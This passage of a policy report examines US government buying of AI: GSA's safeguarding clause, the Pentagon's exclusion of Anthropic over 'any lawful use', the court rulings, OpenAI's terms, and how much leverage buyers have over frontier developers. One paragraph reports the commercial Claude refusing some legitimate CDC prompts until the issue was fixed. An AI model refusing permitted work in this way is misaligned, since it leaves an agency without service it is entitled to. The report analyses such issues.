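The AI clause also rests on executive action. OMB set minimum requirements for buying AI in April 2025, and GSA first drafted a clause in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). GSA published a fuller version on 6 March, intending to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of companies with pre-negotiated contracts. After requests from industry, GSA extended the comment deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of the next Schedule update (Wiley, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026).

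A second draft followed on 17 June. At a public session in July, GSA officials asked for specific suggestions that they could act on, according to Alston & Bird, another law firm. More than 75 comments came in over the summer. On 28 September GSA added the final text to a memo numbered RGO-2026-01, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported. The main changes were these:

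| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI sold to the government or used in working for it | Language models that process government data | Language models that the government buys, including those inside document tools |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | Principles kept | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for American AI | Fully open models exempt from passed-down terms on foreign control |
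| Suspension of a model | – | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |

The first row shows one of the vendors' clearest gains. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains that the March draft covered AI that a contractor used in carrying out a contract, even if the government never used it. The clause could have covered a consultancy that used a chatbot to help draft its reports. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June draft had a narrower trigger but extended beyond the Schedule to other GSA contracts. The final clause excludes a contractor's internal tools unless the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, decides otherwise.

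### The "any lawful use" term

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft came out just after the government's public break with Anthropic, a frontier AI developer that had resisted a similar demand from the Pentagon.

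The health buyers in England, New Zealand and elsewhere asked sellers for more evidence or more care than the law required, but GSA was asking AI vendors to lift restrictions they had chosen to impose. Developers train models to refuse some requests that a government official could lawfully make, such as detailed questions about dangerous pathogens. They may also restrict uses where they know a model is unreliable.

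The case for the term is reasonable. Agencies answer to courts and Congress, and an agency that has built a service around a model doesn't want the vendor to block part of it by rewriting a usage policy. But GSA could have met that concern by requiring notice of policy changes or by fixing the policy for the length of the contract. A ban on refusals goes much further because it prevents a vendor from keeping even the safeguards the agency knew about when it signed.

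GSA withdrew the licence in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, and its coalition partners welcomed the removal of the requirement to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". Vendors had also opposed the March draft, so it is hard to tell whose objections had the most influence. Neither Will nor Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the final version restored the term.

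The clause still overrides any vendor policy that conflicts with it. Wiley explains that this includes terms of service that users accept by clicking a button. For example, a vendor can't use its standard terms to escape the duty to report changes. But the clause no longer includes a licence for any lawful purpose, so a policy against certain uses doesn't conflict with it just because those uses are legal.

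### What a contractor has to do

Most of the clause concerns government data, including data about how officials use the AI. If tax inspectors asked a chatbot about one company hundreds of times in a week, the pattern could reveal an investigation even if no single question did. At the July session, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a test for such information based on whether it is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could work that out from many records together. Will (2026) points out in *‘Hallelujah’* that the final clause defines "government usage context" in nearly the same way.

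A smaller part of the clause concerns how the model behaves. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural limits, or makes the model's answers less accurate. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. When compliance depends on how an agency sets up the model, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to set it up properly.

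A seven-day deadline is short compared with the yearly reports that WHO expects from vaccine makers, and it suits products that change every few weeks. However, the trigger covers weaker safeguards but not stronger abilities. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for help with hacking. If a new version refuses only 70%, the contractor has to report it. If the new version still refuses 95% but gives much more expert help with the rest, the contractor may have nothing to report even though the danger has grown.

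Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each lower the refusal rate by one percentage point, the contractor could regard each as immaterial while the rate falls from 95% to 85%. GSA could address this by measuring each version against the one it originally bought. Like the contractor, German app makers have an incentive to call a change minor.

The government "reserves the right" to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factor it chooses, so GSA doesn't have to rely on the contractor's word. Zava (2026) writes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause also gives the buyer notice of a model change and access to the successor model, so that the buyer can run its own tests. This could work better than notice alone, because an agency that can't try a replacement has little basis for deciding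 whether to keep the service. Zava advises private companies to copy the arrangement in their own contracts. If many did, a developer could satisfy several customers by giving early access once.

### Suspension and the liability cap

The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with performance problems, so GSA became stricter on this point after hearing from industry. Suspension is a useful sanction because an agency can stop using a model while it investigates, without having to prove a breach or end the contract.

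An agency that depends on one model may still hesitate to suspend it. If its staff use the model to process benefit claims, suspending it would delay payments. As with UNICEF and its vaccine suppliers, the threat of suspension is more believable when the buyer has an alternative ready.

GSA can also end a contract for cause. Vendors worried about the cost of removing their systems and moving the agency to a replacement, and the final clause caps a contractor's liability for these decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. If an agency places a $4 million order and removing the system costs $1.5 million, the contractor pays at most $1 million and the agency pays the rest.

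The cap makes risks predictable for small vendors, which might otherwise stay away. Its weakness is that it depends on the order's price, not on the harm or the company's size. In 2025 OpenAI offered its chatbot to federal agencies for $1 each, and a cap of a quarter of that price would be 25 cents. A large developer would probably care far more about losing future government business and the embarrassment of a public termination than about the capped payment.

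### Passing duties down the supply chain

Agencies often buy AI from a contractor that has built a product on someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most of the coalition's members integrate or use models and can't control the companies that develop them. GSA deals with this through flow-down, a contract term that the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors.

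The June draft tied these duties to four roles: developing a model, providing it as a service, integrating it into a product and operating it. It also required contractors to check on the companies in these roles and disclose which models they used, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). BSA, which represents software companies, wanted a narrower scope and warned that the draft would limit the government's access to cutting-edge AI.

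Open-weight models posed a particular problem because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. A contractor can run such a model on its own computers without dealing with the developer, so there may be no subcontract in which to put the duties. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called it unworkable to pass the duties down to these developers. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and releases its own models, proposed a different rule: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

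GSA largely accepted this. Under the final clause, duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a contractor's product sends each question to a developer's servers, the developer handles the data and must accept the terms. If the contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself, the developer never sees the data and has no duties under the clause.

Nvidia's rule makes good sense for data protection, since a company can't leak data it never receives. It causes fewer problems for change notices than one might expect, because a contractor that runs its own copy decides when to replace it. But the developer knows things the contractor doesn't, since it chose the training data and may have seen worrying results in its own tests, and the clause gives the contractor no way to make it reveal them.

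Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies worried that the June draft could exclude open-source AI. In response, the final clause makes an exception for fully open models, which are published with their code and training data as well as their weights. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's terms on foreign ownership and control down to the developers of these models, but the exemption doesn't cover models published with only their weights. This distinction is sensible because outsiders can inspect a fully open model much more thoroughly, though few of the most capable models are likely to qualify.

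The main contractor remains responsible for following the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. As evidence of compliance, it can offer the terms it passed down, its subcontractors' attestations and records of its checks. As with the software rule, much of the evidence will be companies' signed statements about their own conduct.

Small companies may find these requirements hardest to meet. PSC asked for a phased start and warned of disproportionate burdens, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology firms, wanted GSA to match the requirements to the risk. If vetting and paperwork cost $150,000 a year regardless of contract size, they equal 0.3% of a $50 million contract but half of a $300,000 one. If small vendors leave as a result, agencies will have fewer alternatives when they want to suspend a large one.

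### Tests before purchase, audits and other models

Neither Will nor Wiley describes a requirement to test models before purchase for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a secure network, or a requirement for an outside audit of the vendor. The government's right to run assessments comes closest to a testing requirement, and "other factors determined by the Government" could include dangerous abilities, but GSA doesn't have to use this right. The clause also sets no score that a model must reach, whereas a hip implant must stay below a 5% failure rate.

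Assessments of the product as sold may also reveal too little. If the vendor's safeguards work, the model will refuse most dangerous requests, so the government will learn about the safeguards but not what the model could do if someone bypassed them. Finding that out usually requires a version with fewer restrictions and people who know how to test it.

A separate OMB memo from December 2025 lets agencies ask vendors for some evidence before they buy. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists what agencies may require, depending on how they plan to use the model. The list includes the vendor's use of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and the model's scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. This information is useful, but the vendor produces it, agencies can choose not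 to ask for it, and the listed scores don't cover dangerous abilities.

The clause covers only models that the government buys. Wiley explains that it applies when the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. A developer could sell GSA a modest chatbot while using a far more powerful model internally, and the clause would not cover the second model. Unlike WHO, which inspects vaccine factories, GSA has taken little interest in how AI developers test, secure or supervise their models in general.

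GSA might also struggle to add a signed safety statement like the old software form, because its regulation cannot require a certification from a contractor unless a federal procurement statute allows it. This restriction is part of GSA's rules for writing regulations, which appear in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), the January version of the memo that now contains the clause.

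### Ideological neutrality

The most disputed part of the clause concerned truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and had little to do with safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which call for both. OMB's December memo told agencies how to apply the order. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, questioned how a language model could meet the truthfulness standard, since it reproduces patterns in its training data and doesn't check its answers for accuracy. It also criticised the memo for exempting existing contracts.

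GSA put the principles into its drafts, and the June version banned vendors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in their models. EPIC's coalition said the requirement was technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse, and warned that it could make models less accurate and less safe. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that its members couldn't guarantee the neutrality of models they hadn't built. Privacy campaigners and government contractors seldom want the same changes to a procurement rule, and their agreement probably helped their case.

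GSA dropped the ban and the list of principles from the final clause. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Tillipman welcomed the change and said it showed how unworkable the original requirement had been.

Some of the old requirement survives. The government can still ask for documents and testing methods related to the principles and assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but said she didn't know what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also a digital rights group, thought officials could still use the wording to try to coerce a vendor, though with less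 leeway than before.

These worries affect the safety terms as well. The same sentence allows assessments for both safety and ideology, and the government can then suspend the model without waiting for a performance problem. A vendor whose model is suspended after an unpublished assessment may not know whether the model was judged dangerous or politically unwelcome. If developers think politics decides who gets suspended, they will have less reason to invest in safety to satisfy the government. Publishing the tests and pass marks would help vendors predict suspensions, as NICE's published threshold helps drug companies predict its decisions.

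### Reach and enforcement

The clause binds GSA's own contracting staff, including when they run contracts that other agencies use. It doesn't bind an agency that signs its own contract with a developer. Pharmac had the same difficulty with hospital devices. A developer that dislikes GSA's terms may still be able to sell to a large department directly.

Existing contracts come under the clause more slowly. Koses explains that contracting officers may add new rules to an existing contract, but with "appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something in return. GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in an update on 6 November 2026, which should apply it to many companies at once.

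Vendors' reactions were mixed. Palantir had called for GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements in the final version but still thought parts of it could keep companies out of the government market. The clause is too new to have much of an enforcement record, so it isn't clear how often GSA will run assessments or whether it would suspend a popular model over a safety problem.

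GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a temporary departure from its standing regulation that takes effect without the full rulemaking process. In its June notice, GSA had left open whether to use a deviation or a formal rule. A deviation was quicker, but GSA can rescind it with a memo. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has given no dates.

The safety terms may be easier to remove in that process than the neutrality terms. The memo that contains the clause began as part of a campaign to shorten procurement rules, and Koses tells staff to minimise any regulation that isn't based on a statute or executive order, essential to sound procurement, or aligned with the government-wide model text. An executive order requires the neutrality principles, so GSA can't drop them on its own. Anyone who wants to keep or extend the safety assessments may have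 to persuade GSA that they are essential to sound procurement, or persuade Congress to require them, as it did for cars.

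## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a buyer demanding fewer restrictions

GSA dropped "any lawful use" from its civilian clause, but the Pentagon has enforced its own version of the term, using the threat of lost sales to try to weaken a seller's safeguards. In 2026 it excluded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, from its supply chain after the company refused to lift two restrictions on military use.

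### From agreement to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Tillipman (2026) adds in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the military used Claude on classified networks through software from the defence contractor Palantir.

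Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026, those terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning fully autonomous weapons. Only the contract imposed these limits. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

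In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses" on a new platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. He gave staff 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman points out that this wording could cover safeguards built into a model as well as restrictions written in a contract.

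Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the restriction on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for them, given how grave a mistake could be. He defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that AI makes things possible that lawmakers hadn't foreseen when they wrote the existing law. The weapons restriction resembles a drug licence that lists which conditions the drug treats, and a developer that has tested its model is well placed to set such a limit. The surveillance restriction depends more on a view of what the law should forbid, which Congress has more authority to decide than a company does.

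Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

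### An order that reached other customers

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

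Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Treasury, the State Department, GSA and other agencies began cutting ties with the company. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

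When NICE refused to recommend Enhertu, its makers could still sell the drug to other buyers. Hegseth, by contrast, tried to take away Anthropic's other customers, which an ordinary buyer can't do.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. One law is section 3252, which Congress passed as part of a defence act for 2011. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allows only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review a designation.

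| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Manipulate a product so that it fails to work, as the majority read the law |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

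In California, Judge Rita Lin had blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. The administration then removed its labels from Anthropic and let staff and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

In August Lin ruled that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, so a company doesn't become an "adversary" by arguing openly over a contract. Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's warning that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in a new version. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, but the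 government gave her no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had given Anthropic no chance to respond first, and Hegseth had not explained why milder measures wouldn't work. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked.

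The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, disagreed. Katsas wrote that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever, so the company could limit what military systems do even without a remote off switch. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

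On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that the company's support for AI regulation had nothing to do with the decision. The judges also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, the company replied, and in June Hegseth declined to change his mind. The judges accepted that he could make a "clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

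The majority was right that control over training matters more than an off switch. But every AI developer has that control, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in refusing the Pentagon's terms. The majority's view has some force, because a company that objects to a use has more reason to train its model against it. But that reasoning also means that a developer can make itself a supply-chain risk by being open about its safeguards.

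Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that the 2018 Act lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, and concluded that the word covers only deceptive and subversive conduct. She thought Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology industry association, made a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

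Both rulings can stand, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it for unrelated business. The courts disagree more directly about whether the government was retaliating against Anthropic's speech.

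On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

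### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Tillipman examines the parts OpenAI has made public. The company agreed to allow any lawful use, and the agreement refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence. OpenAI says it refers to these rules "as they exist today", which should protect the company if the government later loosens them. Without the full text, outsiders can't check how that would work.

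The deal angered many users, some of whom boycotted OpenAI. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments to the deal. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using its services.

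OpenAI's terms differ from Anthropic's mainly in who decides what they mean. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce, while OpenAI's limits depend on laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's terms gives the Pentagon more discretion. If analysts asked a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it produced profiles of 300 Americans, Anthropic could say this broke its ban on mass surveillance. Under OpenAI's wording, the Pentagon could reply that the analysts were investigating a foreigner and the profiles were incidental.

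OpenAI may still have more practical control than Anthropic had. It says its models run only in the cloud, where it controls access, monitors use and can update the software that detects violations. Such a system could stop a prohibited use as it happens, whereas Anthropic depended on the military to keep its word. But nobody has said publicly what happens if OpenAI's safeguards block something lawful. Hegseth's January policy suggests the Pentagon would want them removed. Altman told employees he hoped that having the best models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

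### Who should set the limits

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who commented on GSA's clause, thinks contracts are a poor way to decide how the military may use AI for surveillance or killing. A contract binds only those who sign it, and they can change it without public debate. The public learned of OpenAI's contract amendments from a social media post by its chief executive.

Contracts are also hard to enforce against a government. Under standard procurement rules, a contractor that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek money later, after the disputed use has happened. Tillipman notes that many of these AI deals may be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard rules and give a company only the protections it negotiated. If a developer supplies its model through another contractor, the developer's own agreement with the Pentagon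 may not govern how the military uses the model.

A vendor also cannot rely on being able to withdraw its product. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

She wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. That makes sense for rules about what a government may do to its own citizens, which shouldn't depend on which company won a contract. But legislation could take years, and until then a contract term may set a specific limit that general surveillance law lacks. The military did use Claude under Anthropic's two restrictions for some time.

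The Pentagon argues that a military can't be subject to a supplier's veto. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. No commander would want to delay an operation while a company decided. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports described in Bot Mutiny, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange, and Amodei told officials he had no objection to how they had used Claude.

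Refusals had already caused trouble for a civilian agency in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a soldier couldn't wait for a fix in the middle of an operation.

The veto argument is a good reason to buy from another company, or to insist on clear restrictions that don't need case-by-case approval. It is a much weaker reason to stop unrelated businesses from using Claude. Tillipman and the Pentagon agree that an AI company shouldn't make the final decisions about military operations. She would leave those to Congress and the courts, whereas under "any lawful use" the Pentagon usually decides what is lawful and a court may review the decision later.

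### What exclusion cost Anthropic

The two-year agreement was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's maximum value. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the FDA.

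Most of the pressure came through *S*, the term in this report's opening formula for the deal's effect on sales to other customers. Anthropic refused anyway. It said that dropping the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it, so part of its cost of complying, *C*, wasn't financial. It may also have expected a court to limit the damage.

It is less clear how much Anthropic lost. The company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, Reuters reports. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave these little weight because her injunction had already suspended the measures she was reviewing. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights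 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's refusal also won it some customers, since the boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store.

### How much the Pentagon needed Claude

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. But the Pentagon couldn't stop using Claude overnight. Tillipman cites a report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the American campaign in Iran at the time of the designation. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that this requirement contradicted calling the product a security risk.

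The government's need for Anthropic's next model weakened the exclusion further. In April 2026 the company announced a project to use its new Mythos model to defend computer networks. Within weeks, according to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, were deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. A government will find it hard to exclude a developer whose model does something important that no other model can.

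### How fast a rival stepped in

OpenAI negotiated its deal in a few days. Altman later called it "rushed" and said it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The deal gave the Pentagon a better alternative to an agreement with Anthropic and made Anthropic's refusal easier to accept. But the Pentagon still depended on Claude that evening, because replacing a model throughout the military's systems takes much longer than signing a contract.

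Competition could also help a government that wanted stronger safeguards. If one capable developer agreed to outside testing, the government could turn away any competitor that refused. The Pentagon already runs its own tests on each new version of Claude before using it, and Anthropic accepted that condition while disputing the other terms.

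## How much leverage governments have over frontier AI developers

A government that turned away every developer that refused outside tests would be relying on how much those developers want its business. Health services can rely on this because few patients can pay for an expensive drug themselves. Frontier AI developers earn almost all their money from other customers, and that is only one of the differences:

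| | Health buyers | Governments buying frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control of entry to the market | Usually the only way to reach most patients | None, since developers sell directly to businesses and consumers |
| Share of the seller's revenue | Small worldwide, but most of what the seller earns in that country | Very small so far |
| Substitutes | Older drugs, other brands of hip, rival vaccine makers | A few rival developers, and switching can take months |
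| Ability to refuse | Strong where budgets are fixed and rules are public | Weak where models are almost free and staff rely on them |
| Knowledge of the product | Expert committees, trials and registries | Some government tests, but mostly what developers disclose |

### Customer and regulator

In 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic first as a customer and then as a regulator. After President Trump's February order to federal agencies, Anthropic kept selling its models to businesses and consumers. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to ensure compliance, and restored them after the restrictions ended. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) takes these events from Anthropic's prospectus for its planned initial public offering.

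A health service that controls which drugs enter its market has almost as much power as a regulator, even if it buys a small share of the world's medicines. The Pharmaceutical Journal's budget figures imply that the NHS spent about £13 billion on branded medicines in 2025/26, less than 2% of world medicine sales, which exceed $1 trillion a year. Pharmac's whole budget is about 0.1% of world sales. Both still get drug companies to accept their conditions. A government that provides 1% of an AI developer's revenue has no such control over the sales that make up the other 99%.

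### What government contracts are worth

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling. The research group Epoch AI puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year, a thousand times the annual maximum of one such agreement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that pace, the company takes in $100 million about every 13 hours. Its revenue had grown by 45% in three months. If that continued, a fixed-value contract's share of revenue would halve within six months.

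Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). At the third-quarter revenue pace, 1% would be $672 million a year. That fits with the company's March court filings, which are covered in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. In them, the company said it expected public-sector sales to reach a yearly rate of more than $500 million in 2026. Its head of public-sector sales also said that this business had quadrupled between December and January, and that he had expected it to reach several billion dollars within five years. A developer that believes such a forecast will accept more demands from government customers than its current sales to them would justify.

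Developers have also been willing to sell to the US government for almost nothing. Under the GSA's OneGov programme, OpenAI and Anthropic each made a $1 offer and Google charged 47 cents per agency. OpenAI has since replaced its offer with half-price usage until the end of 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic now gives 40% off usage with no minimum purchase (FedScoop, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has extended its 47-cent price to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

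GSA says the AI deals have saved $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of 3.5 million federal employees. Agencies would probably have bought much less at full price, so the developers gave up less income than that. But they clearly wanted government users for more than immediate revenue, since these users could lead to later sales and reassure other buyers. The government mostly asked for discounts in return, though it could have asked for safety conditions.

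### A $5 million test and a $200 million delay

The opening section's formula, *C* < *P* − *O* + *S*, implies that a developer should accept a condition that costs less than it would lose by refusing. Suppose one government asks a developer to pay $5 million for an outside evaluation. Another wants the developer to withhold a new model from all customers until the evaluation is finished, and the delay costs $200 million. Both costs are invented, as is the assumption that half of each extra dollar of revenue is profit.

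At first, take *O* (the developer's outside option) and *S* (the effect on its other sales) as zero. The table shows how long the developer would need to recover each cost, depending on how much business it would lose by refusing. The sales figures come from the Pentagon agreement and Anthropic's court filings:

| Yearly sales at stake | $5 million test | $200 million delay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million: the Pentagon agreement at its ceiling | 5 weeks | 4 years |
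| $150 million: Anthropic's existing and expected Pentagon contracts | 3 to 4 weeks | 2 years 8 months |
| $500 million: its expected public-sector sales | 1 week | 10 months |
| $2 billion: a low reading of the "multiple billions" it feared losing overall | 2 days | 10 weeks |

One contract is enough to pay for the test, even if the profit margin is far below 50%. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's operating margin as 11%. At that margin, a $100 million contract would earn $11 million in profit and recover the cost of the test in under six months.

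The delay is a much harder condition to impose, because even a short one could cost $200 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $183 million a day. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, each day of waiting would cost about $9 million in profit, and three weeks would cost over $190 million. Developers release several models a year, and with four releases the tests would cost $20 million a year and the delays $800 million. The Pentagon agreement would still cover the tests, but the $250 million yearly profit expected from all of Anthropic's public-sector business would cover less than a third of the cost of the delays.

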